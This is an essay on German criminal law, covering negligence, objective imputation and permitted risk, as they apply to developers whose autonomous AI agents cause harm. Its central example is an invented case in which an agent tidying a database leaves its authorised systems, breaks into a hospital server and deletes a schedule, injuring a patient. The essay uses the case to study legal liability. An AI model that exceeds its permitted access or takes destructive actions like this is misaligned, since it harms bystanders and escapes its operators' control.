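# Permitted risk and developer liability for harm caused by autonomous AI agents

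## How criminal negligence works and where AI agents strain it

Permitted risk (in German, *erlaubtes Risiko*) is a doctrine of Continental European criminal law covering danger that the law tolerates because an activity is useful and the person doing it has taken the required care. Road traffic is the usual example. Every driver adds slightly to the risk of deaths on the road, but a driver who follows the rules and hits a child running out from behind a parked van has committed no crime.

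An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. The developer builds and releases the agent, the deployer puts it to work in a service or business, and the user gives it a task. If the agent injures someone, a prosecutor would most probably rely on the law of negligence. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024), expects negligence offences to cover most criminal incidents involving AI. German law is a good place to start because it has worked out both negligence and permitted risk in unusual detail. It imposes criminal punishment only on individuals, and a company can at most face a regulatory fine. When the developer is a firm, the possible defendants are therefore its engineers and managers.

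### Punishment and compensation

An injured person needs money for treatment and lost earnings, and the state may also want to punish someone. These aims are pursued in different proceedings with different tests, but people who discuss "liability" for AI often treat them as one.

Compensation settles who bears a loss. An insurer can pay it, and a legislature can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong, which lawyers call strict liability. A criminal conviction is a public judgment that a particular person did wrong and deserves blame. Insurance cannot cover a prison sentence, and a reasonable doubt about the facts counts in the defendant's favour. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) grant that effective compensation, through tort law and compulsory insurance, may be the more pressing matter after a robot accident,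 but prosecutors still get involved when an accident is serious.

How much punishment adds to deterrence is disputed. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a Würzburg dissertation on German law, reports the view that the prospect of paying damages already deters carelessness, often sufficiently. If so, an acquittal does society little harm as long as the victim is paid. This view is weaker where the damages are small relative to the profits, or where the victim cannot prove a civil claim either.

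### The elements of a negligence offence

Suppose a driver reads a message at the wheel and hits a cyclist. A German court has to find several things to convict the driver of negligent bodily harm.

There must first be a result of the kind that the statute names, such as death or injury. If the cyclist swerves and rides on unhurt, the driver has been just as careless but has not committed this offence. (A legislature can make the danger itself a crime, and for some activities it has.)

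The driver's conduct must also have caused the result. Under the standard "but for" test (*conditio sine qua non*), conduct is a cause if the injury would not have happened without it. This test excludes few people, because the injury would also not have happened without the factory that built the car or the friend who sent the message. German lawyers therefore add a further test, objective imputation, under which a harm counts as a person's doing only if that person created a disapproved risk and the risk produced the harm.

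The next element is breach of a duty of care, meaning a failure to take the precautions that the law expects of a careful person in the same role. For the driver, most of these precautions are in the traffic code, but in other fields they are harder to find. Kızılırmak lists four sources: statutes, technical standards, professional customs and, where there is no written rule, a general duty to avoid harm when one's activity puts others at increased risk. Standards bodies write their norms mainly with civil law in mind, and a criminal court treats them only as indicators. A developer who follows industry practice may still be in breach, because that practice can lag behind the state of the art.

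In a new field, this leaves judges to define much of the duty of care case by case, after the harm has occurred. That is in tension with a guarantee in section 1 of the German Criminal Code and in the constitution that an act is punishable only if the law made it so beforehand. Kızılırmak raises the problem without claiming to solve it. Checklists for manufacturers would give more certainty, but they could also turn care into paperwork that protects the firm and does little to reduce the danger.

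The harm must also have been foreseeable. The court asks whether a careful person, before the accident, could have expected this kind of harm. A driver who looks away from the road can foresee hitting someone, and need not have foreseen the particular cyclist or junction involved.

The last element is personal blame. Under the prevailing two-stage approach, the court first compares the conduct with what a conscientious person in the defendant's role would have done. It then asks whether the defendant, given their own education, skill and experience, could have recognised and avoided the danger. Someone who fell below the general standard but could not have done better is not punished. German civil law generally stops after the first stage, so the same person may still have to pay damages.

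Critics of the two-stage approach object that the imagined person is too vague to yield definite duties, and that everything depends on the group from which the court draws that person. Surgeons and lorry drivers belong to large groups with familiar habits, but the group for a developer of an advanced AI agent may consist of a few competing firms. Kızılırmak asks whether developers at OpenAI should have to use knowledge that only a few members of their team, and probably nobody else in the world, possess. A rival theory would measure care by the individual's own abilities from the start. The theories reach broadly similar results in most cases, according to Kızılırmak, but the choice between them could matter for a developer with rare knowledge.

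### When carelessness is a crime at all

A defendant who meets all of these conditions may still have committed no offence. Under section 15 of the German *Criminal Code*, only intentional conduct is punishable unless a statute expressly covers negligence. The statutes on killing and bodily injury cover it, but those on the main computer offences and ordinary property damage do not.

| Offence | Section | Is negligence enough? | Maximum prison term |
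|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent killing | 222 | Yes | 5 years |
| Negligent bodily harm | 229 | Yes | 3 years |
| Unauthorised access to data | 202a | No | 3 years |
| Property damage | 303 | No | 2 years |
| Data alteration, including deletion | 303a | No | 2 years |
| Computer sabotage | 303b | No | 3 years; 5 if the data processing matters substantially to a business or authority, and 10 in especially serious cases of that kind |

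Careless loss of other people's money mostly falls outside the Code too. Section 266, which punishes breach of a duty to look after another's assets, has no negligent form. The exceptions include negligent arson and some kinds of negligent bankruptcy. They matter mainly because they show that the legislature punished carelessness where it wanted to, which makes it hard to treat the gap in the computer offences as an oversight.

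The gap is not about to close. The *Synopse* (2024), which compares current law with the Justice Ministry's draft reform of the computer offences, shows that the draft keeps the wording of the data-alteration offence and adds no negligent version. In August 2026 reform was still only a demand, and it was a demand for narrower criminal liability. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), written for the German Informatics Society, calls for protecting security researchers who break into systems in order to report their flaws.

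According to Petersen and colleagues, section 202a requires someone to overcome a protection against access, and the offence is complete once that person can access the data, even if they never look at it. An agent that gets past a hospital's password has therefore produced the outward facts of the offence before it opens any files. Petersen and colleagues also complain that the offence ignores the offender's "Intention", by which they mean motive. A researcher who knowingly breaks in to help the owner still acts with intent, despite the good motive. But a developer who neither wanted nor expected the agent to break in has no intent, so section 15 rules out liability under section 202a.

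The harder case is a developer who has measured how often an agent breaks out of its assigned systems, and so knows that some break-outs will follow release. Intent in German law includes conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), where a person thinks the offence possible and accepts that it may happen. According to the teaching text *Rechtsgrundlagen Cybercrime* (Pistorius and Wetterau, 2024), this is the minimum required wherever negligence is not expressly punishable. Sachoulidou reports that the criminal lawyer Susanne Beck doubts that such a general awareness of possible damage is enough for intent. Her doubt seems right. Otherwise an ordinary release could become an intentional computer crime because the developer had recorded the risk in a test report, and a developer who never ran the test would be less exposed to liability than one who did.

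### Why the agent is not the defendant

Criminal law punishes acts and blames people for them, so the search for a culprit turns to humans even when an AI agent caused the harm. *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (Gless and Seelmann, 2016) summarises Gerhard Seher's argument that an agent does not act in the legal sense, because legal norms cannot address it as they address a person, and that it bears no guilt, because it lacks the free will to have acted otherwise. In the same volume, Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona set a lower bar for personhood and think that artificial systems may not be far from meeting it. Sachoulidou calls the discussion premature, partly because AI is "narrow" and can do only one or a few specific tasks. That premise is now outdated, but the rest of the case does not depend on it, since punishment can have little effect on an offender with "no soul to be damned,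 and no body to be kicked", however capable the offender is. Nor does the agent count as a person through whom someone else commits a crime. *Mittelbare Täterschaft durch kompromittierte Systeme* (Teichmann, 2026) keeps that category for human intermediaries, such as an employee whom a fraudster deceives, and treats technical systems as tools. Human responsibility for an agent follows the ordinary rules, but these are difficult to apply.

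### Where agents strain the test

With the distracted driver, a court examines the few seconds before the collision. With an agent, there may be no human conduct to examine at that moment. Kızılırmak describes autonomy as a matter of degree. The more a system adapts to its surroundings by its own internal processes, the less detailed control people have over it, and the more their role shifts to the design phase. Any breach then lies in choices people made months earlier about design, testing and release. Customers are also paying for this reduced control. Kızılırmak thinks it unrealistic to want adaptive behaviour in general and still expect the system to hand back control whenever the consequences could be serious. This goes too far for software agents, since a developer can often block a class of actions, such as deletions, until a person approves them. But each block makes the agent less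 useful, and somebody has to decide how many are enough.

Older machines such as lifts could also injure people in ways nobody predicted, but they followed fixed rules. Nobody wrote the rules an agent follows. Its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, and some systems keep learning after release. The two kinds of machine can be hard to tell apart, and the distinction does not settle who is at fault. In 2021 Amazon's voice assistant told a ten-year-old to insert a coin into an electrical socket. Kızılırmak does not class this as autonomous behaviour, because the assistant was repeating something from an internet search, but adds that developers who fail to screen out harmful outputs may be negligent in some such cases. Learned behaviour also depends on human decisions, since people choose the data and the goals and decide when testing may stop.

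AI agents mainly strain the foreseeability requirement. A developer may know that an agent will sometimes misbehave without knowing how. Gless and Whalen-Bridge consider whether releasing a somewhat unpredictable machine among people is negligent in itself, and find that treating it as negligent might be reasonable when such machines first reach the market. In the long term, they prefer strict licensing and civil remedies, and would not punish people merely for developing and selling machines that learn.

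Opacity can make it very hard to prove that the harm would not have happened but for a particular mistake in training, because nobody can reconstruct the path from the original algorithm to what the agent finally did. It is much easier to prove that the harm would not have happened if the agent had not been released. Sachoulidou warns against relaxing the causal test to solve this problem, because a conviction on a simplified theory of causation would breach the principle that punishment requires personal guilt. Sachoulidou would rather leave some cases with nobody criminally responsible. Victims may find this hard to accept, but it follows from that principle.

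Responsibility is also hard to assign because different people and departments design, train, release and monitor an agent, and others deploy and use it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Prosecutors faced it with large companies long before AI, so agents mostly make a familiar difficulty worse. Gless and Whalen-Bridge consider some diffusion of responsibility almost unavoidable. German law adds to the difficulty by letting a careful person assume that others will do their part, unless there is reason to doubt it.

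### The hospital case

An invented case makes it possible to apply the rules to definite facts. A developer releases an AI agent that performs 1,000,000 long tasks a year. In 3 of every 1,000 tasks the agent leaves its authorised systems, meaning the computers and accounts on which it has permission to work. Most of these departures do no damage, but one in 1,000 causes harm, and the harm averages 500,000 euros. The developer could add a further safeguard for 500,000 euros a year, which would cut departures to 1 in every 1,000 tasks. If departures are as likely as before to cause harm, the yearly averages are these:

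| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Departures that cause harm | 3 | 1 |
| Total harm | 1,500,000 euros | 500,000 euros |
| Cost of the safeguard | none | 500,000 euros |

The developer has not added the safeguard. A software firm deploys the agent to tidy a database. During the task, the agent enters a hospital's server and deletes a schedule. This delays an operation, and the patient is injured.

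Negligent bodily harm is a possible offence here only because the patient was injured. If the hospital had restored the schedule in time to prevent the injury, the intrusion and the deletion would have been crimes only for someone who acted with intent, however careless the developer and the software firm had been.

Whether anyone is guilty of a crime depends on several questions. The first is whether the developer created a danger that the law disapproves of or one that it tolerates in a useful product. The second is whether the duty of care required the further safeguard, given its cost and what it prevents. The safeguard would have stopped two in three departures, but nobody may be able to tell whether it would have stopped this one. It also matters whether a careful developer could have expected a task in a software firm's database to end with an injured patient. The developer may have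 relied on the software firm to limit the agent's access, while the firm relied on the developer to supply an agent that stays within its bounds. The hospital's own security is also relevant. Even if no one is guilty of a crime, someone may still have to compensate the patient. A separate question is what would have led the developer to buy the safeguard beforehand.

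## The objective imputation test, step by step

The patient in the hospital case would have had the operation on time if the developer had never released the agent, so the release is a cause of the injury. The software firm's decision to use the agent is a cause too, and so is the hospital's decision to keep its schedule on a server that outsiders could reach. German lawyers use objective imputation (*objektive Zurechnung*) to pick out the causes a person has to answer for. Kızılırmak traces the idea to Honig and says that lawyers regard Claus Roxin as its second founder.

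A court that follows the theory checks four conditions in order. First, the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. Second, it must have created a risk that the law disapproves of. Third, that risk, and not another, must have produced the harm. Fourth, the harm must be of a kind that the broken rule is meant to prevent. If any condition is not met, the harm does not count as the defendant's doing. Someone who acted with intent may still be guilty of an attempt, but a merely careless defendant has committed neither negligent killing nor negligent bodily harm, and German law has no offence of negligent attempt.

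### Causing harm and creating a disapproved risk

The "but for" test of causation excludes very little. In the hospital case, causation would be missing if, for instance, a disk fault had wiped the schedule an hour before the agent arrived.

Most cases are sorted first by whether the conduct created a disapproved risk. The conduct must be objectively dangerous and add to the existing danger, and the law must not approve of the addition. Hefendehl (2024), in the Freiburg lecture notes *Der objektive Unrechtstatbestand*, gives the example of a woman who persuades her rich aunt to take a flight, hoping that the plane will crash, and it does. She wanted her aunt's death and helped to cause it, but the danger of flying is a general risk of life, and the law does not forbid exposing others to it in this way. Permitted risk, such as that of careful driving, belongs to this step of the test.

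A low probability does not by itself make a risk acceptable. German lawyers disagree about whether an assumed infection risk of 1 in 769 was enough for a disapproved danger in the case of an HIV-positive man who had unprotected sex without telling his partner. The risk per task in the hospital case is far lower, with 3 tasks in 1,000,000 ending in harm. But the developer decides once, for all tasks, whether to release the agent without the further safeguard. If harms average three a year and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harm within a year is about 95 per cent. That is the more sensible figure for a court to use, because it describes the risk of the decision the developer made.

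Someone who reduces an existing danger has not created a disapproved one. If A throws a brick at B's head and C knocks A's arm so that the brick hits B's shoulder, C is a cause of the bruised shoulder, but the bruise does not count as C's doing. According to teaching notes from Universität Bonn, this rule applies where the defendant makes the harm less likely, smaller or less serious, and the ordinary justifications of presumed consent or necessity would lead to the same results.

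The exclusion does not apply when the rescuer creates a new danger. Hefendehl discusses a rescuer who injures a small child by throwing the child out of a burning house into a neighbour's arms. The injury is imputable, although necessity may justify it. This limit matters to a developer who argues that its agents make fewer mistakes than the staff they replace. Kızılırmak answers that autonomous systems substitute risks as well as reducing them, since they may cause fewer accidents overall and still make elementary errors that a human would hardly make. A human administrator who tidies a software firm's database is unlikely to delete files in a hospital. The developer did not reduce an existing danger to this patient, because there was none before the agent acted.

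### Producing the harm: the lorry and the cyclist

A gunman shoots a man, who then dies in a fire at the hospital treating him. The gunman created a deadly risk, but a different risk killed the victim, so the death is not imputable to the gunman. The result changes if the death comes from the original danger. When an asylum seeker in Guben fled from an armed group of skinheads, jumped through a glass door and died of the cuts, his death was imputable to the pursuers because the jump was an understandable reaction to the threat.

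For careless defendants, a different question usually decides the case: what would have happened if they had taken the required care? Lawyers call this lawful alternative conduct, and the standard example is a 1957 Federal Court of Justice case. A lorry driver overtook a cyclist at 25 km/h and left a gap of 75 centimetres, when the traffic rules required at least 1.5 metres. The cyclist's head went under the trailer's rear tyres and he died at once. A blood sample later showed almost 2 parts per thousand of alcohol. According to the expert evidence, the cyclist did not notice the lorry at first, then took fright and pulled his bicycle sharply to the left. He would probably have died in the same way even if the driver had kept the proper distance.

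The driver broke a rule, and his overtaking caused the death. Under the prevailing view, however, a harm is not imputable if it would almost certainly have happened despite proper care, and any reasonable doubt favours the defendant (*in dubio pro reo*). The prosecution therefore has to show that proper care would almost certainly have prevented the harm. A reasonable doubt requires concrete signs that the harm would have happened anyway, and a purely theoretical possibility is not enough. The cyclist's drunkenness was such a sign, so the death was not imputable to the driver.

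Roxin would decide the case the other way. Under his risk-increase theory (*Risikoerhöhungslehre*), a harm is imputable if the breach made it more likely. Passing at 75 centimetres made a fatal accident more likely than passing at 1.5 metres, so the death is imputable. Roxin makes exceptions where the harm would certainly have happened anyway and where it is doubtful that the breach raised the risk at all. In Kızılırmak's version of the lorry case, the cyclist would certainly have died even at the proper distance, so Roxin would acquit too. The theories conflict only where death at that distance was probable but not certain, as in Hefendehl's account.

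| What the evidence shows about the omitted care | Courts' test | Risk-increase theory |
|---|---|---|
| It would almost certainly have prevented the harm | Imputed | Imputed |
| It would have lowered the risk but might not have prevented the harm | Not imputed | Imputed |
| It might not have lowered the risk at all | Not imputed | Not imputed |
| It would certainly not have prevented the harm | Not imputed | Not imputed |

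Both theories compare the defendant's conduct with the defendant's own proper conduct, which rules out some excuses. A lorry carrying concrete slabs took a bend at 40 km/h, and a slab flew off and killed a pedestrian. It was no defence that other lorries had taken the bend at that speed without an accident. Likewise, a developer cannot rely on the fact that 997 of every 1,000 tasks stay within bounds. In another case, a driver going too fast in fog hit an overturned car, injuring the man who had just climbed out of it. The driver was still responsible, even though the next driver would have caused the same injury moments later. So a developer cannot argue that a rival's agent would have broken into the hospital just as easily.

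### The missing safeguard

Suppose the duty of care did require the further safeguard, which would have cut departures and harm by two thirds. If nothing more is known about the departure that injured the patient, there is a two-in-three chance that the safeguard would have stopped it. The one-in-three chance that the patient would have been injured anyway is much more than a theoretical doubt, so a court applying the prevailing test would tend to acquit. Under the risk-increase theory, the injury is imputable because omitting the safeguard tripled the risk.

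The safeguard would have prevented two of the year's three harms. The courts' test leads to acquittals for all three, while Roxin's theory imputes all three. If "almost certainly" meant 95 per cent, the safeguard would have to cut departures from 3,000 to 150 to satisfy the courts on its statistical effect alone. A developer who left out a moderately good safeguard would therefore never be convicted on statistics alone, however cheap the safeguard was.

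The two-in-three figure is an average, and evidence about the particular departure can replace it. If the safeguard blocks connections to servers outside an approved list, and the logs record that the agent reached the hospital through such a connection, the safeguard would almost certainly have stopped it. Both theories then impute the injury. If the agent got in by a route the safeguard does not cover, neither theory does. Investigators can also run the task again with the safeguard switched on, which was impossible in the cyclist's case. They would have to rebuild the database and the hospital's server as they were that day, and agents often behave differently from one run to the next. Still, a hundred repetitions would give a much better estimate than the yearly average.

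Kızılırmak is less hopeful about such evidence. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student asking for homework help, "Please die." The cause could have been poor training data, weak safety mechanisms, a misread prompt or gaps in testing, and Kızılırmak considers it nearly impossible to establish which. If such doubts lead to an acquittal, the developer benefits from its own product's opacity. Kızılırmak therefore finds Roxin's approach reasonable for AI, and fears that the courts' test would reward people for taking excessive risks with systems that nobody can examine properly afterwards.

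### Objections to the risk-increase theory

Most objections concern proof. Critics argue that convicting a defendant on a mere increase in risk denies them the benefit of the doubt. Supporters reply that this benefit applies to questions of fact, whereas the link an offence requires between breach and harm is a question of law. If the law requires an increase in risk, the prosecution still has to prove that increase beyond reasonable doubt. Supporters add that nobody can divide a risk into a permitted part and a forbidden part. A driver who passes a cyclist at 75 centimetres creates a risk that is forbidden as a whole, and that risk kills the cyclist.

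The reply about law and fact is logically sound, but it doesn't explain why an increase in risk should be enough in law. The statutes on negligent killing and negligent bodily harm require that the defendant caused the result through negligence. Critics say this wording fits only where there is no serious doubt that care would have prevented the result, and on this point they seem to have the better argument. Under the risk-increase theory, a court in the hospital case would punish someone for an injury that had a one-in-three chance of happening without any negligence.

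Critics also charge that Roxin's theory turns crimes of injury into crimes of endangerment against the will of the legislature, because it requires proof only of a danger. Supporters answer that imputation always depends on a danger the defendant created, and that an injury offence still requires an injury. They are right that a developer whose agents had hurt nobody would commit no offence under the theory. But once somebody has been hurt, the theory does not require proof that the person would have escaped injury without the breach, and this is what the critics object to.

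Critics also complain that judges have no criteria for deciding when conduct has measurably raised a risk. This is a real problem in the lorry driver's case, because nobody has counted how many drunken cyclists die at each passing distance. But a developer may well have counted departures with and without a safeguard, so the objection is weaker for AI agents than for the cases that prompted it.

Sometimes what would have happened depends on another person's decision. Puppe (2008), in *Die Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung und ihre Anwendung*, discusses a junior doctor who, between Friday and Sunday, did not tell the senior doctor about a patient's worrying symptoms. The senior doctor noticed them on Sunday but put off the necessary tests until Monday, when it was too late to save her. The Federal Court of Justice objected to the junior doctor's conviction because the trial court had not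 considered whether the senior doctor might have been just as slow if told on Friday. Puppe thinks this question has no answer in principle, because there is no fact about what a free person would have chosen in a situation that never arose. The benefit of the doubt therefore cannot apply to it.

Puppe's solution, which the Federal Court has since adopted, is that a court must assume the other person would have done their duty. She thinks the risk-increase theory is necessary only where the other person had no duty to help. On this view, a developer that kept its departure figures from the software firm could not escape liability by arguing that the firm would have ignored a warning it was bound to heed. The assumption does not extend to the agent itself, because an agent has no legal duties. If the omitted precaution was a clearer instruction to the agent, the prosecution would have to show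 by tests that the instruction would have worked.

### The protective purpose of the rule

A driver runs a red light, drives on correctly, and two junctions later hits a pedestrian who steps into the road without warning. If he had stopped at the light, he would have reached the spot later and avoided the accident. But the accident is outside the protective purpose of the rule he broke (*Schutzzweck der Norm*), because red lights do not exist to delay drivers' arrival further down the road.

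Puppe asks whether keeping the rule is generally suited to preventing accidents of this kind, or would have prevented this one only by coincidence. She mocks the common textbook question of what the rule "wants" to prevent, and she does not think the lawmaker's motive settles the matter either. If an authority sets a low speed limit so that children can play in the street, a speeding driver who hits an old man is still responsible. In one of her cases, a driver left a village well above the limit of 50 km/h and hit a cyclist at 83 km/h after passing the sign that marks the village's end. If he had kept to the limit, his van would have been too weak to reach that speed by then. A more powerful van could have reached it lawfully, so whether keeping to the limit would have protected the cyclist depended on the engine. The Bavarian court refused to impute the death, and Puppe agrees.

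The boundary remains disputed. In another case, a driver approached a crossing at 140 km/h where 100 was allowed and collided with a car that had failed to give way. At 100 he could not have stopped in time either, but he would have arrived 0.3 seconds later, when the other car would already have crossed. The Federal Court imputed the injuries to him. Hefendehl finds the ruling inexplicable because a careful driver who had set off a fraction of a second earlier could have reached the crossing at the same moment. In Hefendehl's view, the speed limit protects crossing traffic only by letting drivers recognise dangers in time.

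Keeping an agent within its authorised systems is generally suited to preventing damage in other people's systems, so the patient's injury seems to fall within the purpose of a rule requiring such confinement. By Puppe's reasoning, this would hold even if the rule's drafters had been thinking mainly of stolen data.

A missed test before release is a harder case. Hefendehl describes a dentist who gave a 17-year-old a general anaesthetic without first sending her to a clinic for an examination, although she had mentioned a heart problem. She died. The examination would not have revealed the defect, but it would have delayed the operation, and so her death, by a few days. Hefendehl does not impute this shortening of her life to the dentist, because an examination is meant to find dangers, not to postpone them. Similarly, suppose a developer skips a required test that would have taken a month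 and found nothing. If the developer had run the test, the agent would not have been in use on the day of the accident, but that alone would not make the injury imputable.

### Decisions by other people

Imputation can also fail because the victim chose to take the risk. Under German law, an adult who buys drugs, knows what they are and dies from taking them has endangered himself, and his death is not imputed to the dealer. This applies only if the victim was capable of a free and responsible decision and controlled the act that caused the harm. A dealer who knows that the drugs are contaminated when the buyer does not remains responsible because of this superior knowledge. After a passenger died in an illegal street race, the Federal Court held both drivers responsible because they controlled the cars, even though the passenger belonged to the racing scene and might have been driving on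 another day.

Self-endangerment would cover a person who lets an agent adjust their own insulin pump and knows how often it makes mistakes, but not someone the developer never told about the error rate. The patient in the hospital case did not choose to deal with the agent at all, so self-endangerment does not apply.

The first person's responsibility also generally ends if a third party, acting with full responsibility, creates a new and independent danger that alone produces the harm. If a passer-by finds a dying man and shoots him out of pity, Hefendehl would not impute the death to the original attacker. Imputation continues, however, if the third party's conduct is typical of the original danger, or if the defendant broke a safety rule meant to guard against other people's misconduct. A developer that left out required protection against hijacking could therefore not avoid imputation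 by blaming the hijacker.

Ordinary carelessness by others is typical in this sense. Kızılırmak gives the example of an attacker whose victim dies after a doctor treats the wound badly. The attacker remains responsible for the death unless the doctor's mistake was gross. In the hospital case, a clerk's delay in noticing the missing schedule would therefore not relieve the developer of responsibility, but ignoring it for days after noticing might.

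### The agent's own choice

Nobody told the agent to enter the hospital's server. It chose that route itself while tidying a database. If a human contractor had done this, the client could probably say that the break-in was the contractor's doing. Some writers therefore suggest treating the system's conduct like that of a third party who comes between the developer and the harm. Kızılırmak rejects this because AI systems cannot act in the sense of criminal law, but mentions the view that this may change once agents can genuinely learn and remember.

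Many agents now keep some memory of earlier work, so they may soon meet that condition, but it is the wrong one. A free human decision breaks the chain because the person who made it is fully responsible and can answer for it. An agent, however good its memory, is not fully responsible for its decisions and cannot answer for them. Even if a court did treat the agent as a third party, the developer would gain little. Under the ordinary rule, conduct typical of the original danger does not interrupt imputation, and leaving their authorised systems is what makes such agents dangerous.

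The opposite extreme is to treat the agent as a tool, like a screwdriver. This works well when someone deliberately uses an AI system to hurt people. Kızılırmak compares such a person to an owner who sets a dog on someone, and sees no need for any special doctrine. The tool comparison is less helpful when nobody wanted the harm, because a person who gives an agent a goal leaves it to choose the means, which a screwdriver cannot do. Calling the agent a tool also does not show whose tool it was when it deleted the schedule, since the developer built it, the software firm deployed it and a user gave it the task.

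A third approach treats the agent as a source of danger that its developer must control. An owner who leaves a gate unlocked is still responsible when the dog escapes and bites someone, even though the dog chose whom to bite. In *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?*, Bo (2022) develops a version of this approach for the programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. She begins with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. American accident investigators faulted both Uber and the operator in the car, but prosecutors charged the operator and dropped the case against Uber. Bo sees this as part of a general tendency to look first to users when assigning responsibility.

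She argues that programmers' control does not end when they finish programming. They decide how a system perceives its surroundings and reacts to changes, and those decisions continue to take effect while it is in use. A risk is in principle theirs if they could understand, foresee and anticipate it, and if preventing it was part of their function. If an outside company mislabelled the training data, the risk may not be theirs, because they may have had no means of foreseeing the error. If an enemy interferes with a weapon, responsibility for the risk depends on whether the programmers could have anticipated that type of attack and protected the system against it.

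Bo presents this as a theory of causation, but German lawyers discuss much of it under imputation, because it selects among causes by asking whose risk it was. It is the most convincing of the three approaches. It explains why the agent's choice does not relieve the developer of responsibility, and unlike the comparison with a tool, it also limits that responsibility. If the software firm had retrained the agent or removed its restrictions, part of the control and responsibility would have passed to the firm. Bo's criteria do not determine how much a programmer must do about a risk within their control, and she warns against criminalising too much of programmers' work. In the hospital case, her criteria would place the departures within the developer's sphere, provided the developer could have known how often they occur. The duty of care determines whether the developer did enough about them.

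### What the theory adds to ordinary negligence

Objective imputation is the prevailing opinion among German criminal law scholars, according to the publisher's summary of Goeckenjan (2017), *Revision der Lehre von der objektiven Zurechnung*. The book itself criticises the theory, chiefly as applied to intentional crimes. Kızılırmak collects further criticisms. Some critics say the theory has no precise content and often comes down to common-sense notions of right and wrong, and one likens it to an octopus with countless tentacles. Others find it circular, because it explains why causing a harm is unlawful by calling the risk unlawful, or superfluous, because established principles would settle the same cases. Puppe argues that formulas such as "the risk was realised in the harm" fit every problem only because their meaning is unclear, and that they express little more than unease at holding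 someone responsible. Defenders reply that the theory at least makes results more predictable.

The courts have never adopted the whole test. Hefendehl reports that they use objective imputation only for negligence, and that for intentional offences they rely on the intent requirement to exclude remote consequences. Kızılırmak thinks that German courts have hardly applied objective imputation, but adds that the competing theories usually lead to the same results.

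For negligence, the critics are right that asking about disapproved risk repeats the question of breach, because a developer creates a disapproved risk exactly when they fail to take the required care. Lawful alternative conduct and protective purpose are separate from breach. The lorry driver and the dentist both breached their duties, yet the deaths were not imputable to them. Courts need some way to reach such results, whatever they call it. Kızılırmak therefore recommends that courts consider the risk-increase theory for AI systems even if they do not accept objective imputation as a whole.

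## Where permitted risk came from and what it does

A developer breaches the duty of care, and creates a disapproved risk, only by exceeding the danger that the law permits. When machines began to rival nature as a source of danger, German lawyers took up the question of why the law should permit any danger to other people's lives. The term "permitted risk" still covers only dangers that people create.

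### Factories, railways and a runaway horse

In the last quarter of the nineteenth century the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, decided many cases of negligent killing and injury in industrial plants. Kızılırmak reports that most arose from poor protective equipment and technical safeguards. These cases needed no new doctrine, because the owner could have bought better equipment. Railways were a harder case because even a well-run line would eventually cause deaths. According to an account that Kızılırmak could not confirm, a Munich appeal court held in 1861 that running a railway was unlawful because of its dangers. That conclusion follows if knowingly creating a danger is always negligent, whether or not the court actually reached it.

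In 1871 the criminal lawyer Carl Ludwig von Bar described the problem behind permitted risk, though he did not use the term. He observed that some dangerous businesses meet needs people cannot do without, and that anyone with statistics can foresee that these businesses will injure and kill a certain number of people over a long period. In 1895 Alexander Löffler proposed that a risky act should be allowed if the public interest in it outweighs the risk. Karl Binding turned the idea into a legal concept in 1919. He argued that some useful conduct always carries risk, and that people should not be blamed for a risk they could avoid only by giving up the conduct.

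Löffler's and Binding's reasons lead to different results in the hospital case. Löffler would weigh the agent's usefulness against all three harms a year, and might allow them all if the agent is useful enough. Binding's argument covers only the third harm, which is unavoidable in his sense, because the developer could have avoided the other two by adding the safeguard, without giving up the agent. Most modern accounts combine the two ideas. They require that the benefit outweigh the danger and that the developer reduce the danger as far as is reasonable.

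In a well-known 1897 case, the Reichsgericht upheld a cab driver's acquittal on a ground other than permitted risk. His horse tended to catch the reins under its tail, but his employer refused to replace it, and he kept driving because he feared for his job. The horse bolted and injured a passer-by. The court reasoned that nobody could fairly expect the driver to give up his livelihood. The danger was still not a permitted one, because a calmer horse would have served the public just as well and the employer could have bought one. An engineer who asked for a further safeguard and then released the agent under orders might try the driver's argument, but the managers who gave the orders could not.

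By 1939 Hans Welzel was defending risk in more general terms. He warned that a law that tried to remove every danger would turn life into something like a museum. Later writers add that excessive caution does more harm than good, because in 99 cases out of 100 nothing happens anyway. But Kızılırmak points out that people's caution may be the reason nothing happens in those 99 cases.

### The Kalkar decision

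The idea received constitutional backing in a dispute about nuclear power. In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a plant to be licensed only if its operator had taken every precaution necessary according to the current state of science and technology. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more definite criteria for such a dangerous technology, so it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

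The Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Atomic Energy Act. Only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, and it had done so. It did not have to fix the safety requirements in detail, because in the court's view rigid rules would have made people less safe. A statute can instead refer to generally recognised technical rules, which are easy for a court to establish but lag behind new developments, or to the state of the art, which does not have to be generally recognised. The Act went further and referred to current scientific knowledge, so its requirements rise as knowledge grows.

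The Act did not allow the authorities to accept actual damage from a plant, but they could license one even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences would be, the lower it had to be. In Kızılırmak's summary, the remaining risk is acceptable once harm is practically impossible by the current standards of science and technology, and all citizens must then bear it as a socially adequate burden. The court also expected the state to keep watching for dangers and to act if they became probable.

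Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, explains why the court did not demand certainty. Engineers rely on scientific knowledge, which the court described as approximate and always open to correction by new experience. A right to freedom from risk would therefore amount to a ban on technology. Marburger calls a hazard a "risk" if it is small enough to be lawful and a "danger" if it is too great, but concedes that the difference is one of degree. Nothing in the nature of a reactor or an AI agent fixes the threshold, so somebody has to set it.

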